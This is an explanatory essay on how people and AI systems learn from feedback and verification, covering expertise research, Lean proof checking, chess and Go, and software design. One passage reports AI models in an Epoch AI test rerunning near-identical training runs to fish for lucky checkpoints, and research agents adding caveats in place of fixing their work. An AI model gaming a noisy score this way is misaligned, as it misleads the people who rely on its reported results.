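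In a 2005 review of research on doctors' years in practice, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues found that most studies linked more years to worse results on at least some measures of knowledge or quality of care. This does not show that doctors lose skills as they work, because older and younger doctors trained at different times, and measures based on current guidelines favour those who learned them recently. The findings are still evidence against treating years of work as a measure of skill.

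Research on psychotherapists has followed the same people over time, which avoids comparing different generations. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), tracked the results of 170 therapists with 6,591 patients. The data covered an average of 4.7 years per therapist, and nearly 18 years for a few. On average, the therapists' results declined very slightly with experience. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, in *Does practice really make perfect?* (2022), repeated the study and mostly found no link between therapists' experience and their patients' progress.

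Therapy is effective on average, but its results have stayed about the same for more than five decades, according to Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) in *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy*. A therapist has plenty of patients to learn from but can't easily tell why any one of them got better. A patient may recover because of something the therapist said, because of a new job, or because bad periods often pass.

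Measuring results does not seem to be enough, since the clinic in the 2016 study did that routinely. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* describes a second agency that also measured results, but made them part of training and had supervisors discuss them regularly with therapists. Therapists there did improve with experience. This one case can't prove that the discussions caused the improvement, because the agency also put effort into training in other ways. An average of under five years is also too short to show how therapists change over a whole career.

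### Why four decisions a year teach so little

Even accurate feedback teaches slowly when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose an architecture firm bids for four large contracts a year and can quote its price as a single sum or an itemised list. Itemised bids win 60 per cent of the time and single-sum bids 50 per cent, but the firm doesn't know this. At four bids a year, it would need many years of results to detect the difference reliably.

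A statistician would first decide how much error to accept. A common choice is a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of bids needed of each kind is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two error limits. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the answer is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the firm needs nearly 780 bids altogether.

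The same formula applies to a chess player comparing two ways of approaching puzzles. The table shows how long each comparison would take if the player solved 60 puzzles an hour:

| Success rates | Trials of each option | At 60 puzzles an hour | At four bids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 388 | 13 hours | 194 years |
| 70% and 50% | 94 | 3 hours | 47 years |
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 40 minutes | 10 years |

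The bottom row shows why strong cues are much easier to learn. The denominator contains the square of the difference between the success rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number of trials.

The firm could adopt whichever method has won more often so far, even if the difference wouldn't satisfy a statistician. After ten years, with 20 bids of each kind, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that the itemised bids were ahead, about a 10 per cent chance of a tie, and about a 21 per cent chance that the worse method was ahead. In that last case, the firm would learn the wrong lesson despite a decade of careful record-keeping. Most firms would also have changed other parts of their bids in that time, which would make the two methods harder to compare.

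Feedback that explains the outcome can reduce the number of trials. Suppose the format of the price affects only whether clients trust it. They trust 90 per cent of itemised prices and 75 per cent of single sums. A firm whose price they trust wins two thirds of the time, and one whose price they don't trust never wins. Multiplying these figures gives the same overall success rates:

itemised: 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60

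single sum: 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50

If clients say only who won, the firm still needs 388 bids of each kind. If they also say whether they trusted the price, the firm can compare the rates of trust directly, 90 per cent against 75 per cent. That takes about 100 bids of each kind, or 50 years instead of 194, because contracts lost over the design or to a cheaper rival no longer affect the comparison.

Fifty years is still too long, so the firm needs to know why the client did or didn't trust the price. If a client explains that nobody could tell what the foundations would cost, the firm can itemise them in its next bid, after a single failure and without comparing success rates. The explanation identifies what to change, as it does for the student who learns that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket.

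Such an explanation saves time only if it is correct. The client may be giving a polite excuse, or may not know the real reason. The New York doctor had an explanation for every case of typhoid, but he was wrong. An explanation is more trustworthy when the person giving it has seen many more cases, or when the firm can test it separately, for example by asking other clients to find the cost of the foundations in an old bid.

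People can also learn from other people's trials. If 50 firms pooled their records, they would have enough bids for the original comparison in about four years. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning and give medicine as an example. Medical students learn the results of thousands of studies from their teachers, so they do not have to discover each treatment by trying it on patients. They then need practice with feedback to recognise the right cases for each treatment.

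### Does variety make a field wicked?

*Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article from the business expertise publication Commoncog, argues that experience can teach people a lot in some fields where every case is different. A field is ill-structured if the same concept takes very different forms from one case to the next. For example, a competitive advantage may be a patent in one company and a good location in another. People in an ill-structured field may still find out how their judgements turned out.

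No simple rule can predict how long every new software feature will take, because the answer depends on the state of the existing program, the difficulty of the feature and what the team already knows. Yet an engineer who estimates nine days finds out within weeks if the work takes fourteen. Feedback can also be missing in a subject as well-structured as arithmetic, where a pupil whose teacher never returns the exercises may go on making the same mistake.

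The objection is right, so organisations can sometimes improve a wicked environment without simplifying the work. Commoncog suggests that hospitals could send the outcomes of emergency cases to the doctors who first treated the patients, and give those doctors time to review them. The doctors would still see just as varied a mix of patients, but they would learn what happened to them.

Variety still slows learning. If the architecture firm's four annual bids are for a school, a hospital and two offices, a lesson about school clients may not apply to the rest. The firm then has even fewer comparable cases than the calculation assumed. Commoncog therefore recommends that people in varied fields study many detailed cases and compare new situations with parts of old ones, instead of relying on a general principle.

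Better feedback also can't make an unpredictable outcome predictable. Commoncog suggests that investors can make their environment kinder by recording their decisions and reasons in a journal. An investor may well learn from the journal that a successful purchase was lucky, or that the reasons for it were wrong. But if Kahneman and Klein are right that public information contains almost no clue to which shares will rise, the investor won't learn to pick them even from a perfect record of past choices.

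## What makes mathematics and games easy to check?

Someone can spend all evening on a Sudoku and then check the answer in a minute or two, whereas an investor can't check a choice of shares that quickly.

### Solving a puzzle and checking it

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each of these 27 groups must contain every digit from 1 to 9. To check a finished grid, a person only has to look for repeats in each group. Solving the puzzle is much harder. If it gives 30 of the 81 digits, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill in the rest, a number with 49 digits, and normally only one of them is right. A solver can use logic to rule out nearly all of these, but may still fill in twenty cells based on a wrong idea before two 7s turn up in the same column.

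In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. People can widen it through preparation, such as writing an answer key. Checking a competition mathematics answer may otherwise mean solving the problem again, but with a key it takes a moment, and thousands of students can use the same key.

Nobody has proved that the gap has to exist. There may be an undiscovered fast method for solving Sudokus of any size. The open question of P versus NP is whether such methods exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

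An easy check can reveal a mistake without showing where it was made. In Sudoku, two 7s in a column prove that the solver has made a mistake, but either 7 could be the wrong one, and the mistake that led to it may have been made fifteen entries earlier.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematical proof usually takes longer to check than a Sudoku solution, because a reader has to follow every step and mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious. Programs called proof checkers can check the steps instead. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the user writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language where every term has an exact definition. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems.

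Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where an even number is a whole number added to itself. The student writes a = r + r and b = s + s, and concludes that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). Lean accepts this. If the student mistakenly wrote (r + s) + (r + r), Lean would reject that line and display the equation it could not derive. The student finds out within seconds where the proof fails, though not always how to repair it.

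If the kernel has no bugs, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the formal statement may not be what its author meant. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A mathematician who accidentally adds an impossible assumption can therefore get a correct proof of a worthless theorem. Definitions can also surprise people, as when 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero.

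The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how mathematicians deal with these risks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's model Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions that people should ask about an AI-written Lean proof. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the Lean community answered them:

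| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real one? | Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had reviewed many times |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, using about 100 GB of memory each, and got identical proof files |
| Does it prove that statement and no other? | Two separate tools compared it with a fresh copy of the statement, in case someone had changed a definition or slipped in an axiom |
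| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written kernels checked the whole proof; one took 28 minutes and another just over three |

The community certified the proof the day after its release. The fourth question was reasonable, because Lean's official kernel once had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Its developers fixed the bug four hours after discovering it.

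These checks can't show whether a theorem matters. Lean checks a proof that 7 × 13 = 91 by the same rules it would use for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the reasons mathematicians care about the hypothesis aren't in the code. The checks also can't show whether anyone understands a proof. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who predicted that mathematicians would probably accept this proof before anyone understood it.

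### Which tasks are easy to check?

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. Chess and school algebra have most of them, while legal briefs and system designs have few:

| Property | Chess move, rated by a computer | School algebra | Legal brief | System design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Partly; a citation is right or wrong, but lawyers disagree about what persuades | Partly; the program must run, but engineers disagree about good design |
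| Fast to verify | Seconds | Seconds | Hours for a review, months for a ruling | Days for a review, years for the results |
| Scalable: many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Low noise: the verdict closely follows quality | Yes, if the program is strong | Yes for answers, less so for methods | No; the facts and the judge also affect the ruling | No; later requests and changes of staff also matter |
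| Continuous reward: good solutions can be ranked | Yes, in hundredths of a pawn | Barely; right or wrong, with some marks for working | Barely; the client wins or loses | Barely; the cost of later changes is a rough guide |

Some of these high scores for chess are due to computers. A losing player who has only the result of the game can't tell which of their forty moves lost it. The result is also a noisy measure of any one move, because opponents often fail to exploit a bad one.

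Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI. Karpathy says that for an AI to practise a task, the task must be resettable, so a new attempt can begin; efficient, so many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

Wei's list doesn't include resetting, which matters for people as well as machines. A chess player can put the pieces back and try another move from the same position. A lawyer who loses can't go back and file a different brief as if the first had never been filed. The engineer who put the tax rules with payments can't repeat the same two years with the rules elsewhere.

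Both lists describe what a machine needs to learn from very many scored attempts, and neither requires the score to come with an explanation. People make far fewer attempts, so explanations matter more to them, as they did to the architecture firm with its four bids a year. A supervisor who reads three briefs a month and explains what is wrong with each would do badly on Wei's list but might still teach a young lawyer a great deal.

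### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a bad attempt or reject a good one. An answer key for school fractions accepts a bad attempt when a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s. The result, 1/4, is correct, so the student gets a tick and goes on to wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4 by crossing out the 2s. The key rejects a good attempt when it contains a misprint or lists only one of two correct answers. Even the standard keys in AI research contain errors. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) notes that about 6 per cent of the labels for the test images in ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition dataset, are wrong or ambiguous.

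A learner whose correct work is rejected may give up a sound idea, but at least has a reason to look again. If an error is accepted as correct, the learner has no such reason and goes on practising the error.

How far to trust an acceptance depends on how many of the attempts are good in the first place. Let p be the share of attempts that are good, a the chance that the verifier accepts a good one, and b the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then

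share of accepted attempts that are good = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose that one in a thousand is right, and that a careful referee accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 2 per cent of faulty ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of the proofs this referee accepts would be correct. If a proof checker accepts only one faulty proof in a million, 99.9 per cent of the proofs it accepts would be correct. This is why mathematicians could believe Alpöge's proof within a day without reading it.

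Lean achieves this by rejecting a great deal of good mathematics. A textbook proof that any expert would accept fails if it skips one step, so the author has to spend extra time filling every gap. Peer review tends both to reject good work and to accept bad work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on half of those, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which makes nearly 25 disagreements.

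Repeated attempts make false acceptances more likely. If a verifier wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad attempts at random, someone who submits ten different bad attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The students who kept resubmitting code to an autograder had a more reliable verifier, but they too could pass without understanding why.

### When checking is as hard as solving

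Some tasks, as Wei acknowledges, take about as long to check as to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers is one example. Other tasks take longer to check. A writer can produce an essay full of false claims faster than anyone can look them up. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years.

Computer science offers a more general argument that checking a result isn't always easier than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to tell that it has exactly two prime factors.

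Work can be easier to check when the person who makes it also supplies evidence about it. A reader who wants to know whether 8,633 is the product of two primes has to search for factors. If the author adds "89 × 97", the reader only has to multiply the two numbers and check that each is prime. Similarly, anyone who receives a program too tangled to follow can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. The proof checker Lean relies on authors to supply proofs, because it can check a proof but can't determine whether an arbitrary statement is true.

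This works less well when the claim is that something has no faults. A security expert who finds a hole in a program can usually demonstrate it to a colleague in minutes. To show that there are no holes, the expert has to consider everything an attacker might try, and a dishonest author may have hidden one. The same difference appears with proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. On the day Alpöge released his proof, someone else's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in such prose, also appeared online. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. If they had found none, they would still not have known that all 940 pages were sound.

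Checking is therefore much easier than solving when the solution itself is enough to show that it is correct, as in Sudoku, or when its author can attach evidence in a form that a checker can read. A system design comes with no such evidence. The engineer can give reasons for putting the tax rules with payments, but a colleague needs much the same knowledge to judge those reasons as the engineer needed to think of them.

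### What chess and Go players learned from computers

The rules of chess determine the result of every game, but a player needs opponents to get that feedback, and good opponents were once hard to find in many places. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to estimate what players learned from the computers.

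Before 1977, players in the two regions were improving at similar rates. Western players then pulled ahead, and after 1989 the difference disappeared. Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average. Elo ratings measure playing strength and run from about 800 for a novice to nearly 2,900 for a world champion. With 11 more points, a player would score 51.6 per cent against a former equal, instead of 50. The effect is small, but the average includes players in the region who never used a chess computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more.

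The players who benefited from chess computers were weaker than the best one on sale at the time. The benefit was larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were presumably scarcer. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to the computers entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

However, these players were worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunders. A computer may play weakly, but it doesn't miss threats through tiredness, so people who trained against one had less practice at spotting and punishing such lapses. In the terms of Hogarth and colleagues, the cases the players learned from did not quite match the ones they met in tournaments, even though the game gave perfect feedback about who had won.

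Early chess computers mostly served as opponents. In Go, a board game in which two people compete for territory, players began using programs in 2017 that could also rate every move. The program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, in 2016. A year later Leela, a program stronger than any human, became available to the public.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019. It compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance that the program's best move would have given. Before the release, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 per cent. The players made fewer serious errors, and their worst error in each game was smaller. Professionals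 can't use a program during a match, so these games measured their unaided skill.

Players at every level improved, though the weaker and younger ones gained more. They improved even though the program only rated moves as good or bad. They had to work out the reasons themselves, which professionals are unusually well equipped to do.

The study mostly compares play before and after the release, so other changes in those years may explain some of the improvement. Choi and colleagues also measured the quality of moves by the program's own ratings, so a player who only memorised its top-rated moves would appear to have improved. This may partly explain why the gains were largest early in the game, when familiar positions are most common. But the better moves did lead to more wins, so the players learned something useful, whether or not they understood it.

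Strong programs did not suddenly make the best chess players better. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their quality had mostly risen steadily over four decades. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not yet made a noticeable difference. Elite chess players had already had excellent engines for about twenty years by then, whereas Go professionals had never before had anything stronger than themselves to learn from. Better feedback probably helps most when the existing feedback is poor.

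### Does AI improve fastest where checking is easiest?

Wei's bolder claim, the "verifier's law", is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is because many AI systems now learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and adjusts itself towards those that score well, so a fast and accurate score gives it more to learn from.

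The second half of this law is hard to refute, because any problem that AI fails to solve may turn out to be unsolvable. The first half is easier to test, because it implies that AI should advance faster in mathematics than in work without firm checks.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit this prediction. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, 新智元 lists the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, among the million-dollar Millennium problems already solved. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the *Quanta* article that Torres summarises. The Riemann proof succeeded without one of Wei's five properties, since Lean gives no partial credit. A long proof divides into smaller theorems that Lean can check separately, but Lean can't show whether a smaller theorem will help prove the main one.

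AI has done worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave them to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out work on their own. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and computing time for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents dropped their ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments and wrote up the negative results.

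The agents did get feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into their own setup never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress if developers used it in training. They can't tell whether the built-in reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

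A numerical score was not enough for two AI models to solve a research problem either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none of it.

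Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten equally good runs differ only by luck, and their scores follow a bell curve, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The task's score was objective but slow and noisy, and the models exploited the noise. This fits Wei's full list of properties better than the simple idea that AI will master anything it can measure.

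Still, verifiability may not fully explain the contrast with mathematics. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude repeatedly for months, while the research agents worked almost alone for less than a week. The agents also forgot instructions and spent less than half of their budgets for running the model, which suggests trouble with long projects of any kind. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may have handicapped it. Epoch AI also found that newer models failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it in training, so carrying out an idea was difficult for them even when they did not have to think of it.

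Successes in mathematics are also more visible than failures, because an AI system that solves a famous problem makes the news, while few people hear about its failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, chose their two questions in advance and published the failures. A fair comparison would need the number of attempts on each side.

AI has also improved at tasks without exact checks. When Kirgis and colleagues ran trials with the model's reasoning switched off, the papers were too poor to send to the experts, but later versions were better written and better researched. In an earlier experiment of theirs, an agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. Language models learned to write fluent prose largely by predicting the next word in existing texts. A computer can score those predictions exactly, though it can't score an essay that way. Developers can also have people or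 other AI models grade work against written criteria.

Progress of this kind is harder to follow. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's own index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from its work. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

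## Why does software design give such weak feedback?

Programmers get some feedback almost instantly and some only after years. They can find out within a second that a line of code contains a mistake, but may never find out that the whole program would have been better divided another way.

### What a computer can check

Suppose a programmer at the online shop writes a function that adds sales tax to an order. If they leave out a bracket, the editor underlines the mistake in syntax, or grammar, as they type. If they try to multiply the price by the name of a country, a type checker reports that the name is text, not a number. An automated test checks that an order of €100 at a rate of 25 per cent comes to €125. A timer shows how long the function took. The programmer can run all these checks in seconds and repeat them after every change.

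Suppose a programmer writes a function that adds €25 in tax at a shop's checkout. Passing tests don't show whether the shop needed this function. If customers expect the displayed price to include tax, adding €25 is wrong, but the test still passes because the programmer who misunderstood the request also wrote the expected answer.

The checks also don't show how easy the program will be to change, which software engineers call maintainability. Maintaining a system often costs more than building it, according to *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus.

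### Two designs for one index

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, worked out how two designs for the same small program would cope with later changes. The program makes an index in which readers can look up a line of text by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and then sorts all the versions alphabetically. From the line "Clouds bring rain" it produces three entries:

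bring rain Clouds

Clouds bring rain

rain Clouds bring

Both designs divide the program into modules, which are parts that different people can write separately. The step-by-step design has one module for each stage of the work (reading the lines, making the shifted versions, sorting them, and printing them) and a fifth that runs the other four in order. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way. The modules share the stored text, so everyone who writes one has to know exactly how the text is laid out in memory, with four characters in each unit.

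The information-hiding design starts from a list of decisions that are difficult to make or likely to change. Each module hides one of these decisions from the others. For example, only the line storage module depends on how the text is stored. When another module needs the third character of the second word of line 5, it calls a function in line storage that returns the character.

Parnas listed five changes that somebody might later want, and traced which modules a programmer would have to alter:

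| Later change | Step-by-step design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The input arrives in a new format | Input | Input |
| The lines no longer all fit in memory | All five modules | Line storage |
| Characters need a different packing | All five modules | Line storage |
| The program should store the shifted lines in full, instead of a list of where they start | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
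| The program should sort gradually, instead of all at once | Sorting and output | Sorting |

If each change is equally likely to come next, a programmer will have to edit about three modules on average in the step-by-step design and one in the information-hiding design.

The two designs produce the same index. Parnas points out that even the finished programs could be identical, because the software that turns the programmers' code into machine instructions can remove the boundaries between modules. Let R(d) be the runnable program that comes from design d, and let T be any test that works by running it. Then

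if R(d₁) = R(d₂), then T(R(d₁)) = T(R(d₂))

whatever T is. A more thorough set of tests would not help, since every test would examine the same program. The difference exists only in the version that people read and edit.

In practice the two runnable programs would probably differ a little. Parnas warns that the information-hiding design may run much more slowly if programmers build it in the ordinary way, because its modules constantly call one another. A team that chose the faster program might therefore pick the design that is harder to change.

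Parnas reasoned from the designs and did not time anyone making the changes. He also chose the list of changes himself, and the result depends on which changes are needed in practice. If only the input format changes, both designs need one alteration, and the extra thought that went into hiding the other decisions saved no work.

Even Parnas misjudged part of the better design. He specified the order in which the shifting module would supply its lines, and realized only later that this ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. The program worked, but he calls the choice a design error.

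A good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, and Parnas admits that the usual reasons for carefully dividing a program hardly matter at that size. This is a problem for teaching, because an exercise that students can finish in a few weeks is usually too small for a bad design to cause them trouble.

### Four companies build the same system

Somebody has to build an alternative design to find out what it would have cost. The Simula Research Laboratory in Norway did this when it needed a website to keep track of its own studies. Anda and her co-authors describe how it sent a call for tenders to 81 consultancies, received 35 bids and hired four to build the complete system independently from the same 11-page specification. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and all four used the same programming language and similar tools.

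The bids already varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two thirds of the average price. For Norwegian road-building contracts of similar size, that ratio was less than a third as large. Of the four companies that Simula hired, the most expensive charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest.

Anda and colleagues knew of no validated method for comparing the maintainability of whole systems, so they combined code measurements with the opinions of two experienced developers, who spent 60 and 16 hours reading the code. Both experts ranked system A first and system D second, but they disagreed about which was worst. One cared most about size and simplicity and ranked B last, which was large and elaborate. The other cared more about the accepted principles of object-oriented programming, a common way of organising code, and ranked C last, which was small and messy.

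The systems ran side by side for two years. Then Simula moved its website to a new platform on which none of them could run. Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, report what happened when six developers from two companies in Eastern Europe adapted the systems and added a new kind of report. Each developer did all the tasks on one system and then repeated them on another. The second attempt took only about half as long, because the developers had learned from the first and could reuse code. Yamashita and Counsell therefore compared only the first attempts:

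| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, including the client's own time | €25,370 | €51,860 | €18,020 | €61,070 |
| Reliability | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Ease of use | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Maintainability, as judged beforehand | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Average hours for the later changes | 84 | 131 | 59 | 63 |
| New defects, weighted | 15 | 21 | 9.5 | 10 |

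B cost twice as much as A but was harder to use and to change, so a higher price did not reliably buy a better system. The earlier judgements of maintainability were right about B and D but wrong about C, which was the cheapest system and took the least time to change. The developers agreed that C was messy, but it was small enough to learn quickly. Both experts preferred A, but it took longer to change than C or D.

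The experts deserve some credit, because they had warned in their report that C might be easy to change in small ways but could not realistically grow much, and that D would be a good choice for a large extension. The three tasks were all small or medium-sized, so they didn't test that prediction.

Six developers are also too few to settle the order. Two people worked on A, and one took 57 hours while the other took 110. The faster of them beat the only person who worked on D and one of the two who worked on C. A rough calculation shows how many developers a firm answer would need. With the same error limits as for the architecture firm's bids, the number for each system is about

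n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between developers and d is the difference to detect. The two developers on A suggest an s of 37 hours, though two people are a poor basis for an estimate. The gap between A and C was 25 hours. With these values n is 35, so a comparison of two designs would need 70 developers.

An automatic measure of design would avoid this expense. Many programmers look for "code smells", which are patterns that supposedly indicate bad design, such as a single class (a unit of code) that does far too much of the work. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues recorded how long the six developers spent on each of 298 files. After adjusting for file size and the number of changes developers made to each file, they found that none of twelve smells was associated with longer maintenance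 time, and one was associated with shorter time.

That adjustment may hide some real harm, because if a smell makes a developer revise the same file repeatedly, allowing for the number of revisions removes part of the smell's effect. But Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012), in *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, made a simpler comparison of the four whole systems and still found that the usual measures of maintainability contradicted one another. Only large size and low cohesion (classes whose contents have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with more work. So a developer who practised against a maintainability score, which a program can calculate in seconds, might learn the wrong thing.

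### Why the signal is so weak

Simula's researchers had four versions of the same system and recorded the hours worked, but the results were still ambiguous. An ordinary software team has only one version and rarely keeps such records.

The delay alone would slow learning. Simula's systems ran for two years before the change of platform, and in that time a designer may make dozens of other decisions out of the same habits. If the first decision was a mistake, the designer has already practised it by the time the result arrives.

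Building a rival design is expensive. Simula paid the four companies about €130,000 for a fairly small website, then spent another €50,000 on the maintenance work. Few businesses would pay for three extra systems so that their designers could learn from the comparison. A second version from the same team would cost less, but the team would build it using what it had learned from the first, as the developers did when they repeated their tasks in half the time.

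Even a clear failure can have many causes. The developers at company B worked in different offices, and they followed a design method from a textbook, perhaps because they thought the client expected one. Anda and her co-authors suspect that the developers applied it too rigidly. If B's version had been the only one, its owners wouldn't have known that 131 hours was a long time for the changes to take. Even if they had known, they could have blamed the design, the method, the separate offices or the person who made the changes.

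A design can also look good or bad by luck, depending on which requirements change. Simula's old platform identified employees by numbers and the new one used text, so developers had to change how each system fetched its data. A designer who had isolated the data-fetching code would have looked far-sighted. Preparing just as carefully for a thousand simultaneous users would have looked wasteful, because the website had few users.

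Software designers have often left by the time the consequences of their decisions appear. Simula no longer had access to the original developers, so others had to work with their code. The person who maintained B complained to the researchers that "the designer overdid it with a complicated framework". A designer can learn from an explanation like that after a single failure, but this one worked for another company and had little chance of hearing it.

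Finally, competent people disagree about what a good design is. The two experts read the same code and ranked B and C in opposite orders because they valued different things. More data about the systems would not necessarily have made them agree.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, described a more basic difficulty in their 1973 article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They argued that no immediate or final test can show how good a solution is to a problem such as where to build a motorway. Any solution has consequences for many years, and later harms may outweigh all the earlier benefits. Planners also can't build a motorway as an experiment and then easily remove it. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked", a broader idea than Hogarth's wicked environments, where the problem is the feedback.

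Software fits this description only partly, because a team can rewrite a module more easily than a city can move a road. But software, like a road, has no final test. Simula's experiment tested three changes. A request for a large extension a year later might have put D ahead of C, and a further change might have reversed the order again.

### How often do passing tests mean good code?

Software companies use tests to judge AI systems as well as people, and this has produced unusually good evidence of how far tests fall short. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. An AI system gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, which succeeds if it passes tests the system has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems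 that human engineers checked for fairness.

In a real project, a patch that passes the tests still needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code. The maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it, or make it part of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

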